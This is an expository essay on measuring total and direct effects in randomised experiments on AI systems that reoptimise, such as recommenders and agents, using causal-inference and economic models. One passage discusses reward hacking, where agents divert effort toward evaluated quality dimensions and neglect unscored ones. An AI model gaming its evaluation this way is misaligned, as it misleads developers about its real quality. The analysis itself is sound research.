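# Total and Direct Effects in Randomised Experiments on AI Systems That Reoptimise

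## What a randomised experiment measures when the system can respond

A randomised experiment on a deployed AI system randomly divides users, tasks or other units into groups, changes something for one group, and compares the groups' outcomes. Companies call this an A/B test and use it to decide which changes to release. But many AI systems pursue an objective, such as increasing the time people spend in an app or completing a task. When an experimenter changes one thing, such a system may change other things it controls to serve the same objective. The measured difference then combines the effect of the experimenter's change with the effect of the system's response.

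Suppose the operator of a video app stops sending some notifications to a random half of its users. The app's recommender, the software that picks and ranks the videos in each feed, works to maximise viewing time. Users who get fewer notifications open the app less often, and the recommender responds by showing them videos more likely to keep them watching. Users who get all their notifications watch for an average of 60 minutes a day. Removing the notifications would lower this to 50 if the feed stayed the same, but the changed feed raises it to 58. The operator therefore measures a difference of only 2 minutes, because the recommender recovers 8 of the 10 minutes lost, and may wrongly conclude that notifications hardly matter.

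The intervention, Z, is the removal of notifications, with Z = 1 for users who lose them and Z = 0 for users who keep them. The response, R, is the changed feed, and the outcome, Y, is the minutes watched. Reoptimisation means that the recommender chooses a new feed that serves its objective better once the notifications are gone. The offset is the part of the intervention's own effect that the response cancels, which here is the 8 recovered minutes.

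### Potential outcomes and the difference in means

Statisticians describe what such an experiment estimates by giving each person two potential outcomes. *A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments* (2024) uses Yᵢ(1) for person i's outcome with the treatment and Yᵢ(0) for the same person's outcome without it. The effect on that person is Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0), which nobody can observe because each person is in only one group. An experimenter can compute the difference in means, which is the average outcome in the treated group minus the average outcome in the control group.

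The justification is a theorem that Jerzy Neyman proved in 1923 and that the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) sets out. In the theorem, the potential outcomes are fixed numbers and only the assignment is random. The difference in means, averaged over all possible assignments, equals the true average effect.

We can check this with four users. Without the intervention they would watch for 30, 50, 70 and 90 minutes, and with it for 28, 49, 67 and 88, so the average effect is −2 minutes. If chance puts the two lightest viewers in the treated group, the difference in means is 38.5 − 80 = −41.5. If it puts the two heaviest there, the difference is 77.5 − 40 = +37.5. Across all six ways of choosing two of the four users to treat, the difference averages exactly −2. The estimate from a single experiment can be far from the average effect when the sample is small, but rarely is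 when the sample is large.

This argument does not require knowing how the app works. *Beyond ATE* (2025) gives this as a reason to run A/B tests on AI features, since random assignment identifies causal effects even when the system is opaque. The same generality causes the difficulty with systems that respond, because Yᵢ(1) is whatever happens to user i once the notifications stop, including whatever the recommender does about it.

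### Total effect and direct effect

The total effect of an intervention is the change it causes in the outcome when the system is free to respond, and the direct effect is the change it causes when the system's response stays fixed.

Writing this down takes an outcome with two arguments. Y(z, r) is the outcome under intervention z and system response r, while R(1) and R(0) are what the system would do with and without the intervention. With E for the average over users:

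Total effect = E[Y(1, R(1)) − Y(0, R(0))]

Direct effect = E[Y(1, R(0)) − Y(0, R(0))]

In the notification example, the total effect is 58 − 60 = −2 and the direct effect is 50 − 60 = −10. The difference between them, E[Y(1, R(1)) − Y(1, R(0))], is the contribution of the response. Here it is 58 − 50 = +8, which offsets most of the direct effect. With another objective or intervention, the response can add to the direct effect, or outweigh it and give the total effect the opposite sign.

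The formula fixes the response at R(0), what the system would have done without the treatment. An experimenter could fix it at another value, such as one standard feed for everybody, and might get a different direct effect. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis*, a guide to the branch of statistics that splits effects by the path they take, lists several types of direct effect for this reason.

A trial with two groups supplies only one of the two averages needed to calculate the direct effect. Treated users have the feed R(1) and control users have the feed R(0), so no user provides a measurement of Y(1, R(0)), viewing time without notifications and with the old feed. A second app whose recommender never reacts, and where removing notifications reduces viewing time by only 2 minutes, would produce the same averages, 60 and 58. A million more users would narrow the margin of error around −2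 but would not distinguish the two apps. Statisticians say that the trial identifies the total effect but not the direct effect, because even an unlimited sample would not determine the direct effect.

The second app is realistic. Meta (2022) treated reducing Instagram notifications as a problem of choosing which users should receive fewer, since people whose activity depends on notifications may become less active without them. An operator who chooses well loses little viewing time, even if the recommender does not change.

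### Four ways in which a system can respond

Systems respond at very different speeds, and the speed decides which responses a given trial includes.

The quickest response happens within a single task. An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that works through a task in many steps and uses tools such as a customer database. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) experimented on such agents, including one that handles orders for simulated shoppers. Whenever that agent proposed a tool call, the equivalent of a coin toss decided whether the call went to review or ran at once. A review can change what the agent does later, including how many more calls it makes. The effect they define for a review at one step therefore includes everything the agent does differently afterwards, up to the success or failure of the task. This makes it a total effect,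 even though the model's weights never change. The agent's response is complete by the end of the task, so any trial that scores finished tasks includes it.

Personalisation works over days and weeks. A system personalises when it uses someone's past behaviour to choose what that person sees, without any change to the algorithm. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a Chinese short-video platform whose recommender scores videos against a numerical summary of each user's past engagement. A typical feed has about 400 videos a day, so new evidence about a user builds up quickly. In 2022 the platform ran a one-week campaign of clips in which celebrities urged viewers to go to sleep. For a random tenth of users, the platform raised the ranking of these clips between 1 and 5 a.m.

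The campaign was meant to reduce late-night use but raised it by 14.75%. Total use rose by 2.18%, and engagement stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended. Luo and colleagues attribute this persistence to the recommender showing viewers more content of the same type after they responded to the celebrity clips. Each treated user received at most one boosted clip, generally under thirty seconds long, so the clip itself is unlikely to have caused weeks of extra viewing. However, the platform randomised the boost and not the recommender's later update, so any estimate of how much of the lasting effect came from changed feeds rather than changed viewers is an inference from patterns in the logs.

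Retraining changes the algorithm's parameters. In the cycle that Si (2023) describes in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, a model predicts what users will do, the platform ranks items by those predictions, users watch or buy, and the platform uses records of their behaviour in the next round of training. Some platforms run this cycle continuously, while others release a new version only occasionally. In an experiment, the training data usually come from both the treated and control groups. Si gives the example of testing a ranking formula that puts more weight on how long people stay on a video. The treated group gets more long videos, so the pooled data contain more of them, and the retrained model makes different predictions for everyone, including the control group.

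The slowest response is retuning by hand. After a cut in notifications, for example, an operator can give predicted viewing time more weight in the ranking. Someone has to read the results, propose the change and get it approved, which can take weeks or months, so the change may not happen until after the trial has closed.

So the length of an experiment is part of the definition of what it measures. One day after the notifications stop, the recommender has barely responded, and the difference between the groups is close to −10. A month later, when personalisation is complete, the difference is −2. Both figures are correct total effects for their respective dates. A/B tests typically last a few weeks or a few months, according to *Novelty and Primacy* (2021), and the measured effect sometimes rises or falls during that time.

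Such a drift can come from users rather than the system. *Analytics at Meta* (2023) describes a test in which Facebook sent one group only a few notifications for a year. Usage gradually recovered, and by the end it was higher than in the group that received the normal number. Meta's analysts attributed this to a slow change in users' habits, not to the algorithm. Such a change is not part of R, but in a long trial it happens alongside personalisation and retraining, and the difference in means combines the effects of all three.

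An experimenter can switch off some of these responses. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which deals with trials that give only some people access to an AI tool, counts model updates during a study as a threat to its validity and recommends pinning the model version. Pinning prevents retraining, but an agent can still choose new steps within a task, and a system with a memory of its user can still personalise. If an operator retrains every week and wants to know what an intervention will do in normal operation, a trial with a pinned model leaves out any effect that comes through retraining.

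### Adaptive experiments and interference

In an "adaptive experiment", the experimenter changes the assignment as results come in. The term does not mean an experiment on a system that adapts. At the language-learning company Duolingo, Yancey and Settles chose the wording of daily reminders with a bandit algorithm, a method that shifts traffic towards whatever has worked best so far. The algorithm decides who receives which message, so it sets Z. In a different experiment, the same algorithm could produce the response, R. If Duolingo withdrew one popular reminder from a random half of its learners and the bandit compensated by sending other reminders more often, that compensation would be R.

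The words "direct" and "total" also have an older use in research on interference, which means that one unit's outcome depends on the treatment other units receive. Most of causal inference assumes interference away. Vaccines break the assumption, as *Designs for Vaccine Studies* explains, because a person's risk of infection depends on how many others have had the vaccine. *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* gives the definitions that Hudgens and Halloran introduced for such cases. They write Ȳ(z; α) for the average outcome of people with vaccination status z in a group where a share α has had the vaccine:

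Direct effect = Ȳ(0; α) − Ȳ(1; α)

Total effect = Ȳ(0; α) − Ȳ(1; α′)

In studies of interference, the direct effect of a vaccine compares an unvaccinated person with a vaccinated one at the same vaccination coverage, and the total effect lets coverage change as well. These definitions differ in whether other people's treatment is held fixed, whereas the direct effect of an intervention on an AI system holds the system's response fixed. *Methods for Assessing Spillover in Network-Based Studies of HIV/AIDS Prevention* notes that mediation analysis uses the same terms differently. The interference sense also appears in research on AI. *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human-AI Systems* (2026) defines a "total treatment effect" as the difference for human users between treating everyone and treating no one, in a population where people and AI agents influence one another.

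When one model retrains on data from both groups, the system's response to the treated users also affects the control users, which is interference.

### From the trial to other conditions

Random assignment makes the difference in means a sound estimate of how the groups differ under the trial's particular length, system version and share of treated users. Where the system responds separately to each user or task, that difference is the total effect. An operator who reads −2 as the direct effect of notifications will misjudge their effect once the recommender can no longer compensate, for instance because a new rule fixes what the feed may contain.

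It can also be wrong to read the result as the effect of a full rollout, in which everyone gets the intervention. Suppose that the recommender responds only through retraining, that all users share one model, and that the response grows in proportion to the share of users who lose their notifications. The operator removes notifications for 10% of users. The retrained model adds 0.8 minutes for everyone, so the treated group watches for 50.8 minutes and the control group for 60.8, a difference of −10 minutes. After a full rollout, the model adds the whole 8 minutes, and average viewing falls from 60 minutes to 58, a loss of 2. The trial happened to measure the direct effect because both groups had the same response, but it overstated the loss in viewing from a full rollout fivefold.

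Si defines the quantity a platform wants to measure as the difference between two complete histories, one in which every user gets the treatment and the model trains only on their data, and one in which no user gets it. A trial with a shared model produces neither history. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, broaden the comparison by letting users and content creators adjust too. They expect small trials to err mostly against the new version, since the old one still shapes the data and behaviour used to test both.

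The gap can be large. *The Economics of Algorithmic Personalization* reports on Freadom, an app that teaches English to children in India. A randomised trial with 7,750 students found that personalised recommendations raised engagement by 60% in the section of the app that used them. Over five months of deployment, the estimates for students who received personalisation were 2.5 times the trial's benchmark. These later estimates come from an eligibility threshold instead of random assignment and cover different cohorts of students, so the system's own adjustment may account for only part of the increase.

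## How reoptimisation cancels, enlarges or reverses an effect

How much of an intervention a system offsets depends on what the system optimises and what responding costs. A small model with numbers makes this concrete. Let z be the minutes of daily use that an experimenter adds or removes directly. In normal operation z = 0, and removing notifications worth ten minutes makes z = −10. Let r be the minutes that the recommender adds through its choice of videos. Total use is

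Y = z + r

and the recommender chooses the r that makes this objective as large as possible:

V = −½(Y − 50)² − ½(0.25)r²

The first term is a penalty for missing a target of 50 minutes. The second is a penalty for holding viewers through the feed, perhaps because the most gripping videos displace adverts. One more feed minute reduces the first penalty by 50 − Y and increases the second by 0.25r, so the recommender adds minutes until these two amounts are equal.

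In normal operation the recommender stops at r = 40, where use is 40 minutes and one more feed minute would bring a benefit of 10 at a cost of 10. If the experimenter removes ten minutes and the feed stays the same, use falls to 30. Another feed minute would then bring a benefit of 20, still at a cost of 10, so the recommender adds more. It stops at r = 48, where use is 38 minutes and both benefit and cost are 12. The direct effect is −10 minutes, the total effect is −2 minutes and the offset is 80%. These effects are the same as in the earlier notification example, though viewers there started from 60 minutes a day instead of 40.

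### The total-derivative formula

The same reasoning works for any outcome Y(r, z) and any objective V(r, z) that change smoothly. The effect of a small intervention on the outcome is

dY/dz = ∂Y/∂z + (∂Y/∂r)(dr/dz)

The first term, ∂Y/∂z, is the direct effect. In the second term, dr/dz is how much the system changes its response per unit of the intervention, and ∂Y/∂r is how much the outcome changes per unit of response.

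The size of the response follows from the objective. At the best r, a slightly higher or lower r brings no gain, so the slope of V with respect to r is zero. That is true before the intervention and again after the system has reoptimised. Whatever the intervention does to this slope, the change in r must undo. Writing V_rz for the effect of the intervention on the slope and V_rr for the effect of r on it, we get V_rz + V_rr(dr/dz) = 0, or

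dr/dz = −V_rz / V_rr

V_rr is negative at a maximum, meaning that the gain from extra response shrinks as the response grows. The response therefore rises if the intervention makes extra response more valuable and falls if it makes it less valuable. The more slowly the gain shrinks, the further the response moves.

In the example, V_rz = −1 and V_rr = −1.25, so dr/dz = −0.8 and dY/dz = 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Removing ten minutes therefore lowers use by two minutes. The formula is exact here because V is quadratic and Y is linear. With other functions it is an approximation that becomes less accurate as the intervention gets larger.

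A system that maximises viewing time does not necessarily compensate for lost minutes. Suppose every minute brings a benefit of 10, however many minutes the user already watches, so that V = 10Y − ½(0.25)r². The recommender chooses r = 40 with or without the notifications, so the total effect is the full −10. Losing ten minutes lowers V, but it doesn't change the net gain from adding another feed minute, so V_rz = 0. An operator who expects an offset needs a reason to think that the intervention changes this net gain.

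### Costly and slow responses

The cost of responding determines how much of the direct effect survives. Replacing 0.25 with a general cost c gives

dY/dz = c / (1 + c)

If responding carries no penalty (c = 0), the recommender keeps use at 50 minutes whatever the experimenter does, so the total effect is zero. The total effect is half the direct effect at c = 1 and four fifths of it at c = 4. As c grows further, the recommender responds less and the total effect approaches the direct effect of −10.

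The cost c applies for as long as r stays high. Changing r can also have a cost, such as the expense of retraining a model. *Comparative statics with adjustment costs and the le Chatelier principle* (Dekel, Quah and Sinander, 2022) studies a decision-maker who faces such adjustment costs. Suppose moving r away from 40 costs ½(1.25)(r − 40)² in the short run. The recommender then raises r only to 44, and use falls by 6 minutes. Once the recommender can adjust freely, it raises r to 48, and the fall shrinks to 2 minutes.

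Economists call this pattern the le Chatelier principle: the response to a lasting change is at least as large in the long run as in the short run. Paul Samuelson introduced it for small price changes, and Milgrom and Roberts (1996), in *The LeChatelier Principle*, extended it to large ones. Dekel and colleagues show that it holds for almost any adjustment cost, as long as a smaller change never costs more than a larger one. The shape of the cost affects how fast the decision-maker adjusts but not in which direction. Under similar conditions, the principle also applies to a series of decision-makers who each care only about their own period, though they may adjust more slowly, and this case is relevant to recommenders that optimise each session separately.

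These results also require that increasing one part of the response never makes increasing another less worthwhile. This condition holds automatically for a single r, but a recommender that adjusts thousands of parameters may well violate it. Its response could then overshoot and partly reverse.

Fixed costs create a different problem. Suppose an engineer must retune the recommender by hand, at a cost equivalent to 10 units of V. After a loss of ten minutes, retuning raises V by 40, so the engineer does it. After a loss of one minute, retuning would raise V by only 0.4, so the engineer doesn't. A pilot that removes one minute therefore measures an effect of −1, and multiplying by ten predicts −10 for the full change. The actual effect would be −2, because the engineer would retune.

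### When the response enlarges or reverses the effect

So far the intervention has changed only the benefit of an extra feed minute, but it could easily also change how hard that minute is to gain. If people open the app less often, the recommender has fewer chances to show them anything, which may make extra minutes harder to gain. But people who open the app without a prompt may be easier to keep watching.

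Losing ten minutes raises the benefit of one more feed minute by 10. The recommender's response then depends on how the cost of that minute changes. The direct effect is −10 in every row of the table.

| Change in the cost of one more feed minute | Feed minutes (r) | Total use (Y) | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 5 | 52 | 42 | +2 |
| No change | 48 | 38 | −2 |
| Rises by 10 | 40 | 30 | −10 |
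| Rises by 15 | 36 | 26 | −14 |

If the cost rises by 15, more than the benefit, the recommender cuts back and enlarges the loss. If the cost rises by 10, the recommender does not respond. If the cost falls by 5, the recommender replaces the 10 lost minutes with 12, so the total effect has the opposite sign to the direct effect.

A response enlarges the effect when (∂Y/∂r)(dr/dz) has the same sign as ∂Y/∂z. It reverses the effect when the signs differ and the response term is larger in magnitude. The bedtime campaign on the Chinese video platform raised late-night use, which may be a reversal, but the platform did not test this by holding the feed fixed.

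Aiming for a target does not by itself reverse an effect on the targeted outcome. If the cost of a feed minute is unchanged, c/(1 + c) is never negative, because an optimising system gains nothing by adding more minutes than it lost. A reversal requires something else, such as the fall in cost in the table's first row or a mistake by the system.

### Effects on other outcomes

Effects on outcomes outside the objective reverse much more easily. Suppose a researcher also measures harm, perhaps an index of lost sleep, and that a feed minute adds twice as much to it as a minute prompted by a notification:

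Harm = z + 2r

Harm is 80 in normal operation. Removing the notifications would reduce it to 70 if the feed stayed the same. But the recommender raises r to 48, and harm rises to 86. The direct effect on harm is therefore −10, and the total effect is +6.

The recommender's 8 extra feed minutes limit the fall in viewing time to 2 minutes, but they also raise harm. Similarly, when someone opens a window in winter, a thermostat keeps the room warm but the heating bill goes up. A small effect on an outcome that the system controls is therefore weak evidence that the effects on other outcomes are small.

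Economists have studied this problem in workplaces, where rewarding one task changes how much effort workers put into the others. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, give the example of paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect this to make teachers work harder, while opponents expect teachers to drill the basic skills that the tests cover and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

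In the model, a worker chooses effort t₁ on a measured task and t₂ on an unmeasured one, at a personal cost C(t₁, t₂). The employer pays α₁ for each unit of t₁. If the worker already does some of both tasks, a rise in the reward changes effort by

dt₁/dα₁ = C₂₂ / (C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂²)

dt₂/dα₁ = −C₁₂ / (C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂²)

C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which each task gets harder as the worker does more of it. C₁₂ is the rate at which effort on one task makes further effort on the other harder. The tasks are substitutes if C₁₂ is positive, as when an hour of drilling leaves less energy for discussion, and complements if it is negative, as when teaching pupils the basics makes everything else easier to teach.

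When C₁₁ = C₂₂ = 1 and C₁₂ = 0.5, raising the reward by one unit increases measured teaching by 1.33 and reduces unmeasured teaching by 0.67. If C₁₂ is −0.5 instead, measured teaching still increases by 1.33, but unmeasured teaching rises by 0.67. A randomised trial of the bonus that recorded only test scores would find the same improvement in both cases.

Holmstrom and Milgrom use the model to explain why contracts for home renovation rarely reward finishing on time, even though delays are common and disruptive. The builder can divide attention between the deadline and qualities that the homeowner cannot measure, such as care over details. If the job is worthless without that care, the best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus for speed, even if the builder does not mind a risky income. An employer can also protect an unmeasured task by restricting activities that compete with it, which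 is one reason firms limit private business during working hours.

The idea carries over to AI because developers also reward what they can measure. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) compares the links between a worker's tasks to the constraints between dimensions of an AI model's output. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model directly to AI agents. An agent divides a fixed amount of computation among several dimensions of quality, and its evaluators score only some of them. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 measures how far the scores, rather than the developer's real priorities, drive the agent's behaviour. If wᵢ is the real importance of dimension i and sᵢ is its weight in the evaluation, the agent behaves as though the importance were λsᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ. For a dimension that nobody scores,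 this is only (1 − λ)wᵢ.

Suppose two dimensions matter equally, quality grows with the square root of effort, and λ is one half. The evaluation gives the first dimension twice its real importance and ignores the second. The agent acts as though the first were three times as important as the second, so it spends 90% of its budget on the first instead of 50%. An experiment that introduced this evaluation would find a large improvement in the scored dimension while the other got worse.

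Wang and Huang prove that an agent of this kind will underinvest in unscored dimensions, or at least never overinvest in them. The result depends heavily on the fixed budget, which means that a gain in one dimension requires a loss in another. The outcome would be different for complementary skills, like the teacher's.

They also claim, incorrectly, that a dimension receives too much effort whenever the agent overweights it relative to its real importance, provided that effort is equally productive in every dimension. Suppose three equally important dimensions have effective weights of 5, 1.1 and 0.5. Under the same square-root rule, the second receives less than 5% of the budget instead of a third, because its weight, though higher than its real importance, is low compared with the first. To predict where an agent will move its effort, a developer has to know the weights on all the dimensions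 that compete for the budget.

### The envelope theorem

For one quantity, the response hardly matters when the intervention is small: the objective V itself. Let V*(z) be the highest value that the system can reach under intervention z. By the same rule as before,

dV*/dz = ∂V/∂z + (∂V/∂r)(dr/dz)

At the best r, the slope ∂V/∂r is zero, so the second term vanishes however strongly the system responds, leaving only the direct effect, ∂V/∂z. This result is the envelope theorem. Milgrom and Segal (2002) show in *Envelope Theorems for Arbitrary Choice Sets* that the formula holds for any set of options wherever V* has a derivative. It therefore applies to a recommender that chooses from a finite list of possible feeds, except where the best choice switches from one feed to another and V* has a kink.

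In the example, V is −250 in normal operation. Removing ten minutes lowers it by 110, to −360, if the recommender responds, and by 150, to −400, if it does not. The formula gives a change of −100, since ∂V/∂z is 10 and the intervention is −10. Ten minutes is evidently not a small change, because the recommender's response raises V by 40.

Now suppose the experimenter removes one minute. V falls by 10.1 with the response and by 10.5 without it, and the formula gives 10. Making the intervention ten times smaller makes the saving from the response a hundred times smaller, 0.4 instead of 40. The offset in viewing time is still 80%, because use falls by 0.2 minutes with the response and by 1 minute without it.

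An operator who tests a small change and measures exactly what the system maximises can therefore ignore the system's response, but few operators are in this position. In the example, viewing time is only one part of V and harm is not part of it, so for both outcomes the response matters just as much for a small intervention as for a large one.

### Predicting the response to one change from a test of another

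If the response follows from an objective, a test of one intervention should contain information about others. Georgiadis and Powell (2022), in *A/B Contracts*, develop this idea for pay. A firm earns a margin m on each set of knives and pays its door-to-door sellers α per set. If the average seller sells a sets, the firm's profit per seller is (m − α)a, and raising the rate changes it by

(m − α)(da/dα) − a

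The first term is the profit from extra sales. The last is the direct effect, the higher pay for sets that the seller would have sold anyway. With a margin of $20, a rate of $5 and 30 sales per seller, raising the rate by $1 directly costs the firm $30 per seller, and it needs a little over two extra sales from each to recover that. The firm can find out how sellers will respond by raising the rate for a random half of them.

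Georgiadis and Powell then ask what this test implies about other contracts, such as a bonus for reaching a target. In their model, a seller works until the reward for slightly more effort equals the added disutility. The change in effort is the change in that reward divided by the curvature of the seller's problem, which has the same structure as −V_rz/V_rr. The curvature at the current contract does not depend on which new contract the firm tries, so the firm can learn it from one test. It can then predict the response to any other small change by calculating its effect on the reward for extra effort. The firm must also know how its sellers value money, including how much they dislike risk. For large changes, it needs further assumptions about how disutility and output vary with effort.

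The same method works for the minutes-of-use example, where removing the notifications raised the benefit of a feed minute by 10 and r by 8, or 0.8 per unit. If the operator instead kept the notifications and raised the cost of each feed minute by 5, we would predict from this ratio that r would fall by 4, from 40 to 36. Solving the model gives the same answer. However, the operator needs to measure r as well as viewing time to use this method.

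Georgiadis and Powell checked their predictions on data from an online experiment by Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope. Participants alternately pressed the "a" and "b" keys for ten minutes and scored a point for each pair. Six groups of between 532 and 566 people received different piece rates or bonuses, and their average scores ranged from 1,883 to 2,188. Georgiadis and Powell used two groups with the same type of contract to predict the average scores of the other four. The mean error was 1.59%, compared with a typical difference of 6.4% between groups. In simulations based on the same data, a contract designed from one such test achieved about 68% of the extra profit available to a firm that knew everything about its workers.

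The method did worse when the test paired a piece rate with a bonus. The mean error was still only 2.16%, but the largest was 10.7%. People promised a bonus for 2,000 points tended to finish just above that number, because they could see their running score and adjust their effort as they went. The model assumes that each person chooses one level of effort at the start, so it missed part of the response.

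The firm needs more tests when effort has more dimensions. With M dimensions, the curvature is a table of M(M + 1)/2 separate numbers, and each test gives M equations. The firm therefore needs at least (M + 1)/2 different test contracts, rounded up, which is two for two dimensions and 51 for a hundred. It must also be able to infer each dimension of effort from what it observes. An operator can often log an AI system's choices in more detail than a firm can watch its sellers, but a recommender may have many settings to adjust and so require many tests.

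These experiments show that a model of optimisation can accurately predict how people respond when they have ten minutes to do one simple task. They don't show whether it would do so for a recommender or a language-model agent. Georgiadis and Powell also assume that workers respond to the test contract without trying to influence what the firm learns from it. A worker who expects high output now to lead to lower pay rates later might hold back, so the test would understate the response.

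### Approximate optimisation and unknown objectives

Real systems rarely find the exact maximum, and small errors in optimisation can greatly change the effect on an outcome. Suppose the recommender makes only half of the best adjustment after losing ten minutes. It raises r to 44, and the total effect is −6 instead of −2. If it overshoots by half, it raises r to 52 and the total effect is +2. Poor optimisation can therefore reverse an effect that perfect optimisation would only partly offset.

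Knowing that a system is close to its maximum is not enough to predict even the sign of the total effect. After the loss of one minute, the best r is 40.8, and any r between 40 and 41.6 leaves V within 0.4 of its maximum. That is a small shortfall compared with the 10 units by which the intervention itself lowers V. Yet across that range of r, the total effect on viewing time varies from −1 to +0.6. The envelope theorem explains why. V is almost flat near its maximum, so large differences in the response change V only slightly.

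The theorem also depends on optimisation. In *The converse envelope theorem*, Sinander (2019) proves that the envelope formula is equivalent to a first-order condition, which requires that small changes in the choice bring no gain. Suppose the recommender starts at r = 30, well below its best level of 40. The loss of one minute then lowers V by 20.5 if the recommender does not respond, and by 10.1 if it responds by adding 0.8 minutes. The response roughly halves the effect on V, whereas for the optimised recommender it reduced a loss of 10.5 by 0.4. An intervention that prompts engineers to retune a neglected system can therefore appear better than it is, because the measured effect includes the correction of an old mistake.

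The operator often does not know what the system maximises. Even in the key-pressing experiment, pay was not the whole objective. The basic model predicts that people will make no effort if their score does not affect their pay, but a seventh group paid this way averaged 1,521 points. Georgiadis and Powell had to add a term for other motives, such as enjoying the challenge. A trained AI system may likewise behave in ways that its developers' stated objective does not explain.

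Wang and Huang assume only that an agent behaves as if it were maximising an objective, whether or not it literally does so, and they propose a test of this assumption. A researcher varies the agent's budget of tokens, the units of text that it processes, and the relative cost of spending them on different dimensions of quality. If the agent's choices contradict one another, for instance by choosing A over B in one condition and B over A in another when the budget allowed either each time, no single objective of this type can account for them. Consistent choices would support using an objective to predict behaviour under similar conditions, but several objectives might fit them equally well.

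To predict the direction of a response, Dekel and colleagues need to know only whether the intervention makes higher choices more attractive, not by how much. An operator who is confident that lost notifications make extra feed minutes more worthwhile can predict that the recommender will not reduce r, if it optimises at all, but cannot predict the size of the offset. In the model, a total effect of −2 can come from a direct effect of −10 when c is 0.25, −4 when c is 1, or −2 when c is so large that the recommender does not respond. Telling these apart requires either measuring c or running an experiment that holds the feed fixed.

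## Theory of identification: what must be randomised or held fixed to find the direct effect

The −2 minutes in the notification trial could arise because removing notifications reduces use by 10 minutes and the recommender recovers 8, or because it reduces use by only 2 minutes and the recommender does not respond. Adding a third arm, or randomly assigned group, distinguishes these cases. Users in this arm lose their notifications but keep the feed they would have had with notifications.

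| Arm | First app | Second app |
|---|---|---|
| Notifications, feed free to change | 60 | 60 |
| No notifications, feed free to change | 58 | 58 |
| No notifications, feed held as it would have been with them | 50 | 58 |

Logging the feeds in a two-arm trial could not replace the third arm. A second app could have a recommender that changes the feeds exactly as the first app's does, but users who watch for just as long with either feed. A two-arm trial would record the same feeds and viewing times for both apps, yet the direct effect would be −10 for the first app and −2 for the second.

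The third arm works because it measures viewing under the missing combination of no notifications and the old feed. Most of the theory concerns what an experimenter can learn when that exact combination is hard or impossible to produce.

### Controlled, natural and interventional effects

The simplest way to hold a response fixed is to impose the same one, r, on everybody. The result is the controlled direct effect:

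CDE(r) = E[Y(1, r)] − E[Y(0, r)]

An operator can measure the controlled direct effect of notifications at feed r by giving everyone that feed and randomising only the notifications. Each feed the operator might choose has its own controlled direct effect.

The direct effect used so far, E[Y(1, R(0)) − Y(0, R(0))], is called the natural direct effect. It is defined by holding the system's response to each user at what it would have been without the intervention. The contribution of the response, E[Y(1, R(1)) − Y(1, R(0))], is called the natural indirect effect. James Robins and Sander Greenland introduced both quantities in 1992 under other names, and Judea Pearl gave the direct effect its present name in 2001 (Miles, 2022, *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*).

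The controlled and natural effects can differ even when the system does not respond at all. Take an app where half the users like sport and half like cooking, and where the recommender gives everyone their favourite subject with or without notifications. Average viewing in minutes depends on both the notifications and the subject:

| | Favourite subject | Other subject |
|---|---|---|
| With notifications | 60 | 40 |
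| Without notifications | 50 | 20 |

The total effect and the natural direct effect are both −10. If the operator shows everyone sport, removing the notifications lowers sports fans' minutes by 10 and cooking fans' by 20, so the controlled direct effect is −15. Subtracting this from the total effect leaves +5, which arises because notifications matter more to people who dislike their feed, not because the recommender responded. Miles points out that this difference, known as the portion eliminated, cannot be used to distinguish a response from an interaction of this kind. It does measure how much of the total effect would disappear if everyone had feed r.

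Interventional effects replace each user's own response with a random draw. Let G(0) be a feed drawn from those that similar users have with notifications, and G(1) one drawn from those that similar users have without them. The interventional direct and indirect effects are:

E[Y(1, G(0))] − E[Y(0, G(0))]

E[Y(1, G(1))] − E[Y(1, G(0))]

In the sport and cooking app, a draw that ignores taste gives half the users the wrong subject, and the interventional direct effect is −15. If the operator knows each user's taste and draws only from users who share it, the interventional direct effect is −10, the same as the natural direct effect.

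Interventional effects need weaker assumptions than natural effects, which is why they are popular, but Miles proves that the interventional indirect effect can be nonzero even if no individual has an indirect effect. Suppose a recommender responds to the loss of notifications by giving half of its users a more gripping feed, which doesn't change how long they watch. The other half would watch for 20 minutes more with that feed but don't get it, so the recommender's response recovers no watch time. The interventional effect is instead calculated as if feeds were assigned by random draw. Half of the users who would respond to the gripping feed would then get it, so the interventional indirect effect is an average of +5 minutes per user.

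VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen, whom Miles quotes, expect such a complete mismatch only in extremely unusual settings. A recommender that optimises gains little by changing feeds for people who will not react. But when targeting is good, the interventional effect is too small. If the recommender gives the gripping feed only to the half who respond to it, it recovers 10 minutes on average, while the interventional effect is still +5. An operator who cannot tell the two kinds of user apart beforehand would get that same +5 whether the recommender had recovered everything it could or nothing.

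### Adjusting for the response after treatment

After a two-arm trial, estimating the direct effect by comparing only users whose feeds turned out alike can give badly wrong answers. In the first app, suppose half the users are loyal and half are casual, and everyone with notifications gets a plain feed. Loyal users watch for 80 minutes and casual users for 40, an average of 60. Without notifications, each would watch for 10 minutes less if the feed stayed plain. The recommender keeps loyal users on the plain feed, so they watch for 70 minutes, but it switches casual users to a gripping feed, which raises their viewing from 30 minutes to 46. The average is 58, as before.

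Among users with a plain feed, those with notifications average 60 minutes. Without notifications, only the loyal users still have that feed, and they average 70. Removing notifications therefore appears to add 10 minutes, when its direct effect is −10. Random assignment made the two arms alike, but the recommender then changed the feed for only some users, and those whose feed stayed the same differ from the rest.

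The assumption that would justify adjusting is called sequential ignorability. It requires the experimenter to assign the intervention at random, and it also requires the response to be as good as random among users with the same assignment and the same measured characteristics, C. With ⊥ for "is independent of", the second requirement is

Y(z′, r) ⊥ R(z), given Z = z and C

for any combination of z, z′ and r. Under this assumption, the experimenter can reconstruct the missing average from the two arms by what Miles calls the mediation formula:

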